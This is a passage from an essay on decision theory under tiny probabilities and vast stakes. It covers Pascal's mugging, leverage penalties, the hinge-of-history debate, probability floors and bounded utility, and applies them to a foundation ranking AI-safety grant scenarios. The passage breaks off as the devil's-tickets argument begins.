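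Strong evidence can overcome a prior like this. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a prior of 10^−68 needs about 226 bits to reach even odds. This is not much evidence. If you toss a coin 100 times and write down the results, you end up believing in a sequence that you would have given a probability of about one in 10^30 beforehand. Yudkowsky notes that your eyes send your brain around a megabit every second. If only 10^11 of the 10^80 life-centuries belong to people with organic bodies on their home planet, you can learn that yours is one of them by looking around an ordinary room.

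He extends this to people who work on reducing existential risk. Perhaps 10,000 people in history will make a major contribution to the project that saves the galaxies. Being one of them rather than any other human adds a factor of 10 million to the improbability, or about 23 bits, which is small compared with the 226. He thinks the experience of donating to such a charity can provide those 23 bits of evidence, as long as few people hallucinate doing it.

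This step is much weaker. Clicking a payment button shows that you have donated, but not that the charity is part of the project that saves the galaxies. Looking around a room shows that you live early in history, but not that people who live early decide what comes later. Yudkowsky takes that last claim "at face value", and most disputes about AI strategy concern claims of this kind.

He also rejects the popular argument for modesty that most people who believe they are saving the world are deluded, so you probably are too. He says the same reasoning should convince you that you are wrong to think you live on Earth, since real early humans are so rare.

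### Evidence that can never be enough

Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits of evidence, enough to favour a claim by 10^(10^100) to 1. Under Yudkowsky's absurdly generous limit, the evidence a human brain could take in over a century would favour a claim by at most 10^(10^26) to 1.

The "Muggle" of Yudkowsky's title is the person who must go on disbelieving the mugger even after the sky opens. Yudkowsky then imagines the Muggle working at a physics institute, where a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit every telescope observation. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. A rule meant to protect the Muggle from muggers now forces him to reject these equations despite the evidence, because they would give people today too much influence.

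Bayes's theorem solves part of the problem. Suppose the Muggle had assigned a probability of one in a billion to seeing the sky open that day. Seeing it raises his probability for the stranger's story from 1/*X* to about a billion divided by *X*. Multiplied by *X* lives, that is a billion expected lives, so he hands over the five dollars. He would do the same if the stranger promised to save far more lives, because only the strength of the evidence affects the result. His behaviour is now sensible, but his state of mind is odd, because he pays while still certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky finds the reasoning suspiciously clever.

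Yudkowsky would give up the prior if he were in the Muggle's place. Somebody with well-calibrated beliefs should almost never see evidence that favors a claim by 10 billion to one after giving that claim a probability of 10^−100. If it happens, either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the prior was wrong. He would admit his mistake, pay the stranger, and listen carefully. But he wouldn't do this if the stranger only asked him to imagine the evidence in the sky. He admits that this is inconsistent and attributes it to limited computing power. A mathematician might likewise give a theorem a 50% chance of being true until somebody shows her a lemma that makes it obvious.

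The comparison with the lemma fails because the mathematician changes her mind as soon as she thinks of the lemma, while Yudkowsky has already thought of the sky opening and still won't change his. Suppose you think there is a one in 10^12 chance that you will see the sky open, and that seeing it would lead you to give the stranger a 1-in-1,000 chance of telling the truth. You must then already give his story a probability of at least 10^−15, and the stranger can easily name a number large enough to exploit that.

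Betting behavior leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the sky has opened above the stranger, and he adds that if his story is true, a certain obscure company will fail next week. Many people would then take a small bet on the failure at generous odds, which makes no sense if they think his story has practically no chance of being true. So probably nobody really holds a prior of 1/*X* for the largest numbers. This is a serious objection to the penalty as a solution to Pascal's mugging, but it matters less to a planner, whose claims need at most tens of bits of evidence.

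### Paperclips, copies and infinite universes

Hanson's argument treats you as a random draw from all the people involved, so it depends on who or what is included in the draw. Suppose a stranger offers 3↑↑↑3 paperclips to an AI that values only paperclips. The offer affects no people, so counting people gives the AI no reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky's more general version replaces people with nodes in a causal graph, which is a network of things linked by cause and effect. If the graph is finite, a random node has at most a 100/*X* chance of being in a unique position to affect *X* others. This bound applies to the paperclip offer, but it requires the AI to reason as if it might have been a paperclip.

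Bostrom's dialogue raises a similar difficulty. The mugger promises the 10^18 happy days to Pascal himself, so a penalty based on the number of people affected would have no effect. Counting days of life instead of people would restore the penalty, because today would then be the one day in 10^18 on which Pascal's choice determines whether he gets the others.

Lowering the prior is harder to justify when the people at stake are copies of you. Suppose *X* copies of you exist, and a stranger will visit one of them and kill the others unless that copy pays. Before any copy knows whether it will be visited, all of them can ask which policy would be best for the group. Since every copy follows the same policy, their choice matters whichever copy the stranger visits. The story is wildly improbable, but the number of copies gives no reason to lower its probability to 1/*X*.

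It isn't clear what a random draw would mean in an infinite universe. Someone in the discussion of *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* points out that the universe might be infinite and much the same everywhere, so no point would be easier to single out than any other. Yudkowsky answers that if the problem arises only when infinity is involved, perhaps infinity is the cause.

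### Choosing a prior for its results

Some people would rather refuse the mugger as a matter of policy. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and if people paid anyone who named a large enough number, more strangers would name large numbers. This is no longer a reason to refuse once the mugger has opened the sky, because someone who can do that has easier ways of getting five dollars than lying.

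This is good advice for a funder too, because it separates numbers the funder can check from numbers somebody has picked. If you can follow the arithmetic showing that a project will save 20,000 birds rather than 2,000, you should value it about ten times as much. But the policy doesn't fully answer the mugger. If his story has even a 10^−15 chance of being true and every life counts equally, the lives at stake outweigh the harm of attracting any number of frauds.

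Others simply adopt a prior that makes an action's effect less likely in proportion to its size and gives infinite effects zero probability. Philosophers call this response "dogmatic", usually as a criticism. They object that people should form their beliefs from evidence and then decide what to do, instead of choosing beliefs to avoid an unwelcome decision.

The dogmatist can reply that Occam's razor has no better support. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the last toss is still 50–50. To learn anything from the first 99, you had to favour simple patterns before you saw them, and justifying that preference by experience would be circular. But many other starting assumptions would also let us learn, including ones that favour simple patterns everywhere except for one cherished belief, so being able to learn from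 them doesn't tell us which to adopt. The reply shows that everybody needs some unproved starting point, but not that the penalty should be 1/*X*.

A dogmatic prior helps a planner sort arguments. The planner can still act on a reason to think that a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, but can dismiss an advocate who says only that nobody can rule the project out and that the payoff would be enormous.

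### Whether we live at the most influential time

MacAskill (2020) makes a related argument about planning for the far future in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He measures people's influence by the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilization that goes on to settle the stars. If so, we should spend now. If not, we might do better to invest, since money earning 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

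MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random draw from everybody who ever lives. The probability that you are among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your probability of being among the million most influential is one in 10^18, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence favouring the claim that you are that influential by about 10 million to one, or 23 bits. MacAskill estimates that a good randomized trial with a *p*-value of 0.05 favours its hypothesis by only about 3 to 1, and he doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight.

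Yudkowsky thinks we can gather 226 bits of evidence by looking around a room, so 23 bits should not be hard to find. MacAskill compares two deals from a pack of cards. Any particular order of 52 cards has a probability of about 10^−68, roughly the same as Yudkowsky's prior for living on Earth, yet you believe the order you see. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. He calls such a result "fishy" because another explanation would make it likely. When we seem to be unusually important, the other explanation is that we have reasoned badly. Current events are vivid, and people who want more action on extinction have a motive to conclude that the danger is great.

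The two positions are closer than their numbers make them appear, because they concern different claims. The 226 bits of evidence establish that we live early, and MacAskill agrees that this matters. He thinks our living on a single planet justifies a major update, and he gives even more weight to fast economic growth, which can't last. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would reach 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. But he thinks these facts only support the claim that the next few thousand years are unusually influential. Anyone who argues for spending now needs further evidence that this century is more influential than the next.

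Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assumes a very long future, whereas people who fear extinction think the future may be short. When the size of the future is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/*N* over the possible populations, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average population. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential, so the prior is at least 10% of that, or 1 in 77,000. This is about 13 orders of magnitude above 1 in 10^18, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes about 13 bits of evidence instead of 57. Mogensen is right about the averaging. His higher figure comes almost entirely from futures that end soon, but those are the futures that work on extinction is meant to prevent.

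Toby Ord suggests replacing the random draw. He imagines a decisive event with some unknown chance of happening each century, and for that chance he uses a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point that favours values near zero or near one. If the event hasn't happened in *n* centuries, the chance that it happens in the next is 1 in 2*n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 4,000.

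MacAskill replies that Ord's answer depends heavily on what you count. If you count people instead of centuries, with 100 billion born so far and another 10 billion this century, the same method gives about 5%. It would also imply that the most influential people very likely lived in the past. At the start of human history, it would have given a nearly 99% chance of the event coming within the first 2,000 centuries. And it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest", for which a random draw seems fine. MacAskill would rather treat our early position as evidence than build it into the prior. That method seems cleaner, but either way the answer depends more on the choice of prior than on any argument about AI.

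### The simulation reply

Simulations might also explain apparent leverage. If an advanced civilization ran many detailed simulations of its ancestors, most people who seem to live just before the galaxies are settled would be simulated, and what happens to the real galaxies wouldn't depend on them.

Yudkowsky considers a case with 10^20 simulated lives like yours for every real one. Your chance of being the real one is then about one in 10^20, which reduces a stake of 10^80 life-centuries to an expected 10^60. He denies that the leverage penalty forces anyone to believe in such simulations when the stakes are at most 10^80, since ordinary experience already gives us enough evidence that we have that much leverage.

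Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, takes the possibility more seriously. He argues that either simulated people do not greatly outnumber unsimulated people like us, or we are simulated ourselves. He thinks this disrupts the usual case for longtermism, which assumes that we live very early in a civilization that will one day fill the accessible universe.

A discount of this kind applies about equally to every project whose value lies in the far future, so it mostly cancels out and doesn't change how the foundation ranks the early scenario against the obscure design. It would matter if the foundation were also considering malaria nets. If simulated people can suffer, a net helps a child whether or not the child is simulated, while a project to save the galaxies can work only if we aren't simulated.

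### Penalizing the foundation's scenarios

Yudkowsky says that applying these lessons to actual charities is probably a bad idea. Nearly all the improbability of having a large effect on the future comes from being an early human, and people already have overwhelming evidence that they are early humans. The discussion below therefore extends Hanson's idea beyond its original purpose.

If the foundation's baseline leverage is the average for comparable projects, and no project has negative leverage, at most one project in *k* can have *k* times the baseline or more, because a larger share would raise the average. A claim to have *k* times the baseline can therefore start with a probability of 1/*k*. Evidence that favours the claim by *k* to 1 brings it to roughly even odds. The table gives the strength of evidence needed in bits and in trials, where a trial is an independent piece of evidence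 as strong as MacAskill's 3-to-1 trial.

| Claim | Starting probability | Bits needed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early: 3 times the leverage | 1 in 3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| D, obscure design: 10,000 times the leverage | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 8 or 9 |
| E, vast future: 100,000 times the leverage | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 10 or 11 |
| E, vast future: a billion times the stake | 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 19 |

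The middle and late scenarios involve no more leverage than the baseline, so they need no extra evidence. The early scenario assumes more. If we would still have baseline leverage when that assumption is false, the early scenario starts with a 4.2-in-a-million chance of making a difference, slightly below the middle scenario's 5 in a million. One trial's worth of evidence raises it to 5.5 in a million. A count of the people now working on the problem might well provide that much evidence.

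The obscure design starts with a 0.002-in-a-million chance of making a difference. The two independent tests imagined earlier, each favoring the claim by 90 to 1, together provide 13 bits of evidence and raise the claim's probability to about 45%. The project then has a 4.5-in-a-million chance of making a difference and ranks third. The same tests put the project first when the foundation began with a 1-in-1,000 prior. One more piece of evidence at 3 to 1 would put it first here too, with a 7.1-in-a-million chance.

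For the vast future, the penalty can also apply to the exaggerated stake, which shrinking the leverage estimate did not change. Penalizing the stake as well lowers the project's expected value from 1,000 to about 0.00000000004 in the table's original units, and raising the claim from a billion to a trillion does not change that value.

The penalty on the stake is also the most disputable part, because it assumes that people should count their own early position as evidence against a hugely populated future. Carlsmith defends a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, which gives a possible world more weight in proportion to the number of people in it. A future with a billion times as many people then gains a factor of a billion, which cancels the billion-to-one improbability of living at its beginning. Under this rule, the vast future would be worth about 0.02, and the applicants could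 make it rank first again by claiming a stake a few hundred times larger. The foundation should also check whether it set the scenario's probability as low as 1 in 10^12 partly because the promised population seemed absurd. If so, a separate penalty would count the same doubt twice.

Measuring evidence in bits also makes it easier to judge what the applicants send. A letter stating that the technique would cut the risk by 10 points is almost no evidence, because the applicants would probably have written it whether or not the claim was true. Each of the independent tests provides about 6.5 bits.

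## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A planner who uses a probability floor treats any probability below a chosen threshold as zero when making a decision, whereas one who uses a leverage penalty still multiplies a minute probability by a huge stake. If Pascal had used a floor of one in a million, he would have refused Bostrom's mugger whatever the promised reward, because he gave the mugger only a 1 in 10^16 chance of keeping his word.

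The threshold applies to decisions, not beliefs, so it avoids the problem of Yudkowsky's Muggle, who gave the stranger's story a prior probability too low for any evidence he could receive to overcome. If the sky opens above the stranger, the probability of his story can rise past the threshold, and the story then counts in the decision.

### From Bernoulli to Monton

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to Nicolaus Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician who devised the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value (a half of $2, a quarter of $4), and there is no longest game, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay much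 to play. Bernoulli explained this by saying that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

He didn't say how small. The table lists three later answers, with the value that each gives to the St. Petersburg game.

| Proposer | Floor | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has this chance of dying on a given day, and sensible people ignore it | $13 |
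| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | This is the gap between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake | $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Nobody need plan for a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row | $50 |

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people ought to ignore very small probabilities however much is at stake, because in some situations a person who maximizes expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes the weaker claim, as Kosonen describes it, that a rational person may ignore small probabilities but doesn't have to.

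A planner might also want a threshold because nobody can estimate very small probabilities well. Someone who estimates a probability at one in a trillion usually could not distinguish it from one in a quadrillion, and if the stakes are large enough, that thousandfold uncertainty determines the result of the calculation. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends rounding down on similar grounds. Rethink Priorities, which researches how to compare charitable causes, also offers it as one of the decision rules in a tool that helps donors build a portfolio.

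### Outcomes, states and tails

A rule for ignoring probabilities below a threshold must specify what it applies to. Defenders have proposed ignoring improbable outcomes (what you end up with), improbable states of the world (what brings the outcome about), or the tails of a distribution (its best and worst ends).

Kosonen has an example in which these give different answers. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100. A red ticket pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on number 51 and nothing on the rest. A blue ticket is the same except that number 50 also pays $100. The blue ticket is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody should prefer the red one. The example uses an unrealistically high floor of 3% to make the arithmetic easy to see.

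| What the rule ignores | Red ticket | Blue ticket | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: any prize with less than a 3% chance | $5.05 | $5.00 | Red |
| States: any group of numbers with less than a 3% chance | $5.00 | $5.00 | Tie |
| Tails: the best 3% and the worst 3% of results | $5.11 | $5.11 | Tie |

If you ignore outcomes, you drop the $100 prize from both tickets and spread its probability over what remains. The red ticket then pays $10 on 50 of 99 numbers and the blue ticket on 49 of 98, so blue, the better ticket, loses. If you ignore states, you compare the tickets number by number and drop numbers 50 and 51, which leaves them identical. If you cut the tails, the tickets also come out equal. In the last two cases, you can break the tie with the full expected values, which are $6.00 for red and $6.90 for blue.

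Another problem with ignoring improbable states is that it can make preferences between pairs of options circular. Suppose a lottery draws one of 100 numbers at random, and the rule ignores any chance below 2%. A jackpot ticket pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, a safe ticket pays $10 on every number, and a mixed ticket pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 on all the others. The jackpot ticket beats the safe one, because its 2% chance of $1,000 meets the threshold and is worth $20. The safe ticket beats the mixed one, because the rule ignores the mixed ticket's 1% chance of $1,000. But the mixed ticket beats the jackpot ticket, because they differ only on number 2, which the rule ignores, and on numbers 3 to 100, where the mixed ticket pays $1 more.

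Barrington (2022) argues more generally, in *Deontological decision theory*, that ignoring states is a serious problem for rational choice, partly because the result always depends on how you divide the world into states. Cutting the tails avoids both faults, and Kosonen finds it the most plausible of the three versions. It is still vulnerable to a trick described below.

### A risk measured by the minute

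Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-100 chance of happening this century. If the risk is the same at every moment, the chance of it happening in any particular minute is about 1 in 5.2 billion, since a century has about 52.6 million minutes. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would therefore count the risk when it is stated per century but ignore it when it is stated per minute, even though the danger is the same.

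Any outcome that can be described in more detail can be split this way. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. Counting equally good outcomes as the same doesn't help, because extinction on a Tuesday differs slightly in value from extinction on the Wednesday, so every date would still fall below the threshold. Cutting the tails avoids this problem, because splitting an outcome into finer pieces doesn't change their order from worst to best, so the same pieces stay in the middle.

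For a planner, the sensible unit is the period over which the decision has effects, so the risk for a thirty-year treaty should be measured over thirty years. People could still disagree about the exact period, but a factor of two in its length matters far less than a factor of 50 million. Lewis's allowance, under which a chance counts if it reaches one in a million on any reasonable division, has much the same effect.

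The choice of threshold faces a similar objection. If a probability just above the threshold counts in full, a large enough prize at those odds still beats any given sure good, while the same prize at slightly longer odds counts for nothing. So even Monton's threshold permits choices that look fanatical. Defenders can make the threshold vague to soften the jump, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide what to fund. A published threshold of one in a million would also encourage applicants to report a probability of 1.1 in a million instead of 0.9 in a million.

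### Many small choices

An engine inspection before a flight might have a 1-in-2-million chance of preventing a crash. An airline that considers each flight separately and ignores probabilities below one in a million would skip the inspection to save money. Over ten million flights, it should expect five crashes that the inspections would have prevented.

Monton and Smith reply that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. The airline is choosing a policy, and the chance that the policy leads to at least one crash is over 99%. This is a good reply, and it also covers risks described minute by minute, since ignoring the danger in each minute amounts to a policy of ignoring it for the century.

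The reply is harder to apply when the choices belong to different people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth, and many defence stations, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. If every operator ignores their own chance because it is below the threshold, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they would probably have stopped it. In another of these cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys a moment's excitement and runs a negligible risk from the falling bullet, so the shot looks good for each of them, but it will very probably injure somebody.

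To avoid such results, people have to ask whether the group's chance is above the threshold, so they need to know who belongs to the group. Kosonen points out that if we count only people now alive, we and future generations may together act badly, and if we count everyone who might face a similar choice anywhere, hardly any probability will be small enough to ignore. The right choice for one operator would also depend on how many stations exist on the far side of the galaxy, which is odd because nothing there affects the asteroid overhead.

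Considering the group's payments together still gives nobody a reason to pay a mugger, because they all depend on the same doubtful powers, as with Thornley's stranger.

### Paying to lose a way out

A series of trades can exploit anyone who ignores probabilities below a threshold, even someone who does so by cutting off the tails of the distribution of outcomes. Kosonen gives an example with a threshold of 2%. You hold a ticket for a draw that picks one of 100 numbers. If it picks any of 98 of them, you win $1. If it picks either of the other two, a coin toss decides whether you win $1 or lose $1 million, but you may walk away with nothing before the toss.

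1. Before the draw, the chance of losing the million is 1%, so you ignore it. If you never walked away, the ticket would be worth 99 cents to you.
2. You know that you will walk away. Once one of the two numbers has come up, the chance of disaster is 50%, which no floor excuses you from considering.
3. Allowing for that, your ticket is a 98% chance of $1, worth 98 cents. Your own future good sense seems to be costing you a cent.
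4. A trader offers to cancel your right to walk away for half a cent. You accept, because the ticket is then worth about 98.5 cents.

You paid for something you could have had for free by keeping the original ticket and staying for the toss. You also gave up your only protection against losing a million dollars, and you would have made the same trade for any size of loss, even a trillion.

This happens because a floor violates Independence, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Mixing lowers the probabilities in both gambles, which can push some of them below the floor, where they are ignored.

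A defender might again appeal to policies and say you could save the half-cent by deciding at the start to stay for the toss whatever happens, and sticking to that. But if one of the two numbers came up, you would have to accept an even chance of losing a million dollars in order to win one. Kosonen says no reasonable view recommends this, which seems right. Judging the whole policy helped with the airline because the danger was easy to miss when each flight was judged alone. In this case it makes the danger easier to miss, because the 1% chance looks negligible only from the start.

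Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers several other ways to avoid this problem and concludes that it undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. Much of the argument also counts against other theories that violate Independence. Dropping the threshold doesn't protect a person from every money pump, since according to the thesis, people whose scale of value has no upper limit can be exploited by a different series of trades. The result is therefore a serious objection to thresholds as a theory of rational choice, but not a reason to return to unlimited expected value.

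A foundation won't meet this trader, but it may face the same pattern in a contract. Suppose a research project has a one-in-two-million chance of producing something dangerous, and the foundation has the right to stop the work if warning signs appear. If the foundation ignored probabilities below one in a million, it would put no value on that right and might sign it away to save a day of legal work. If warning signs then appeared, the chance of harm might be one in two.

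### The foundation's five scenarios

The foundation can apply a one-in-a-million floor to its original estimates in at least two ways. It can drop every scenario whose probability is below the floor, or every scenario in which the grant's chance of making a difference is below the floor.

| Scenario | Probability | Kept? | Chance of making a difference | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 25% | Yes | 7.5 in a million | Yes |
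| B, middle | 50% | Yes | 5 in a million | Yes |
| C, late | about 25% | Yes | 0.83 in a million | No |
| D, obscure design | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 10 in a million | Yes |
| E, vast future | 1 in 10^12 | No | 1 in 10^12 | No |

If the foundation applies the floor to the probability of the scenario, it excludes only the vast future. This is the floor's best result. When the foundation shrank the leverage estimate, the applicants could make up the difference by claiming a stake 160 times as large, but with a floor, no stake they claim, however large, would help.

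If the foundation applies the threshold to the chance of making a difference, it also removes the late scenario, an ordinary future with a one-in-four chance of happening. It keeps the untested obscure design, which still ranks first and would get about 44% of a divided grant. The threshold can't screen out an inflated leverage claim, because the inflation raises the project's estimated chance of making a difference above the threshold.

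The size of the grant also affects which projects pass the floor. Suppose that the foundation pays in ten instalments, that returns don't diminish, and that it applies the floor to each instalment. The early scenario's probability falls to 0.75 in a million and the middle one's to 0.5 in a million, so the foundation ignores both. The obscure design's probability falls to exactly one in a million, so it still counts. The foundation would then fund only the least credible of the four AI projects.

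Ignoring scenarios below a probability threshold is safer, but the result depends on how the planner describes the scenarios. A critic could divide the early scenario by company, country and month until each version had less than a one-in-a-million chance. The applicants for the vast future could include their theory in a broader scenario, "physics turns out to be very different from what we think", which might well have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

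The result therefore depends more on which probability the foundation applies the threshold to than on where it sets the threshold. If it uses the chance of making a difference, any threshold between 0.83 and 5 in a million leaves the same scenarios. Switching to the probability of the scenario brings back the late scenario.

The order of the steps also matters. After the foundation had adjusted each leverage claim for its likely error, the late scenario had a 1.4-in-a-million chance of making a difference and the obscure design had a 0.0025-in-a-million chance. The same floor would now keep the late scenario and drop the obscure design, but the adjustment had already ranked the obscure design last, so the floor adds little. The floor should serve to stop a huge stake from outweighing a tiny chance, and the foundation should apply it after checking the leverage. It should apply the floor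 to the chance that a fully funded programme could work, not to the chance that one payment changes the result. Measured that way, the early, middle and late scenarios all pass easily, and the vast future still fails.

### Floors and spending on extinction risk

A probability threshold matters most to people who fund efforts to prevent human extinction, because the stakes are very large and each donor's chance of affecting the outcome is very small. Kosonen's thesis examines three ways a threshold might undermine that spending, in the chapter with the same title as Kosonen's 2023 paper on the far future. The chapter's estimates date from 2022 or earlier.

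A probability threshold might exclude the risk of extinction. Kosonen cites a 1-in-15-billion chance that an asteroid ends humanity in the next hundred years, a figure between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50 for a pandemic, and at least 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction. A threshold of one in a million would exclude only the asteroid. Ignoring the tails of the distribution, its worst and best outcomes, would not exclude even the asteroid, because extinction falls in the middle. A future full of suffering would be worse, and other futures would be better. A tail-cutting rule therefore does little to restrain spending on unlikely disasters.

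A probability threshold might also exclude the enormous futures that make extinction so bad, such as those in which people settle other planets or create digital minds. Kosonen compares giving $10,000 to malaria nets, which saves about 2.5 lives, with giving the same sum to three kinds of work on preventing extinction. The last column assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years.

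| Use of $10,000 | Cut in the risk | Future lives needed to match the nets | How long humanity must be expected to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

Based on natural risks alone, humanity can expect to survive at least another 87,000 years, which would include about 12 trillion lives. The AI safety donation would then save about 1,200 lives in expectation, some 480 times as many as the nets, even if humanity never settles space. The other two causes would save fewer lives than the nets. Human-made dangers shorten the expected future, but the AI donation still saves at least as many lives as the nets unless the risk of extinction stays above about 32% per century.

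Everything in the AI row depends on the assumption that $1 billion would reduce a 1-in-1,000 risk of AI catastrophe by 1% of its size. Kosonen takes this from Greaves and MacAskill, who call it conservative, but leverage estimates like this need checking. If the money achieved a thousandth as much, the nets would do better.

A floor is most awkward for the donor if it applies to the chance of making a difference, and its level then matters a great deal. With Monton's floor, the AI and pandemic donations count but the asteroid donation doesn't. With a floor of one in a million, none of the three counts and the donor should buy nets. Kosonen replies, as before, that donors should count their collective chance. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of AI safety work is above both one in a million and Condorcet's floor, but below Buffon's.

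Kosonen concludes that floors don't undermine the case for the far future. If people should count what the group can do, the group's chance is large enough to matter. If they shouldn't, floors lead every operator to stand by while the asteroid hits the Earth, which is a reason to reject floors. The argument is strong against someone who uses a floor to dismiss all work on extinction, but it gives less support to any particular project. A donor who accepts that $1 billion of AI safety work would be worthwhile still has to find out whether the team asking for $10,000 would add anything.

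## Bounded utility and the price of refusing long odds

A planner can refuse the mugger by setting a probability floor and ignoring chances below it, or by keeping every probability and limiting how much any outcome can count. On a bounded utility scale, each addition to an already enormous payoff counts for less than the one before, and total utility never passes a ceiling.

### A scale with a ceiling

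One simple bounded scale is

*u* = 1 − e^(−*v*/*k*)

Here *v* is the value of an outcome on an unlimited scale, such as a number of happy days, and *k* sets how quickly utility approaches the ceiling. When *v* is small compared with *k*, utility is almost exactly *v*/*k*, so doubling the payoff nearly doubles the utility. Utility is 0.63 when *v* equals *k* and 0.993 when *v* is five times *k*, and it never reaches 1.

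Bostrom's Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10^16 that the mugger will keep his promise, and his wallet is worth one happy day. Suppose he sets *k* at 10,000 happy days, or about 27 years. Keeping the wallet then has a utility of 0.0001. The promised reward can't have a utility above 1, so the offer is worth at most 10^−16, a trillionth as much as the wallet. Pascal should therefore give up at most a trillionth of a happy day, which is less than a tenth of a microsecond, however many happy days the mugger promises.

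On this scale, a gamble is worth taking only if its probability is higher than the utility of the stake, which for small stakes is about the stake divided by *k*. Pascal should refuse odds worse than 1 in 10,000 when he stakes a day, and worse than 1 in a million when he stakes a hundredth of a day. The ceiling therefore works like a probability floor that rises with the stake, but it avoids some of a floor's faults. Dividing a catastrophe into minutes doesn't change Pascal's decision, because he still adds up all the minutes. He also keeps the Independence principle, so he would not give the trader anything to cancel his right to walk away.

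Choosing *k* is difficult because a low value gives too little weight to very large numbers of people, while a high one can still favor gambles at very long odds. A government that set *k* at one million lives would rather save 10 million people for certain than take a 99.9% chance of saving 8 billion. Setting it at 8 billion lives avoids this, but a donor could then have to give up saving one person for a gamble with odds only slightly better than 1 in 8 billion.

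The formula also has no lower limit. An outcome as bad as −10*k* has a utility of about −22,000, and worse outcomes have far lower utilities. Yudkowsky's original mugger threatened to kill people instead of promising rewards, so he could still get the five dollars from someone who uses the formula. Stopping him requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be, which is harder to defend than an upper limit because the billionth year of someone's suffering seems as bad as the first.

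### The foundation's scenarios under a ceiling

If the foundation sets its ceiling at ten times the ordinary stake, it can use the same formula with *k* equal to ten ordinary stakes and multiply the result by 10. An ordinary stake then counts as 0.95, and a stake a billion times as large counts as 10.

| Scenario | Chance of making a difference | Expected value without a ceiling | Expected value with a ceiling |
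|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 7.5 in a million | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| B, middle | 5 in a million | 5 | 4.8 |
| C, late | 0.83 in a million | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| D, obscure design | 10 in a million | 10 | 9.5 |
| E, vast future | 1 in 10^12 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |

The vast future drops from first place to last, and its applicants can't raise its rank by claiming a larger stake. It would overtake the obscure design again only if the ceiling were above ten million ordinary stakes, so the ceiling's exact height hardly matters.

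The other four scenarios keep their order because they have the same stake. The obscure design still ranks first, and if its applicants claimed a 20-point reduction in risk instead of 10, its value would double. A ceiling doesn't correct inflated leverage, so the foundation still has to check the claimed reduction. The ceiling also barely affects modest differences in stake. On Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29% more if AI research is automated in 2035 instead of 2027, and it counts for 27% more under this ceiling.

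The foundation is now treating a future with a billion times as many people as only about ten times as good. Someone who thinks every life matters equally can't accept that as a statement about value, but might accept it as an attitude to risk, because expected utility theory allows utility to level off even if value does not. Ordinary risk aversion wouldn't protect Pascal from the mugger, though. If he maximized the expected square root of his happy days, the mugger could still win by promising more than 10^32 days instead of 10^16.

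### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that everyone who ranks gambles must accept one of three unwelcome results. In their opening example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps, each for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket that will almost certainly fail, and dies that night.

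| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 13,808 | 10^13,808 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

The argument has three steps:

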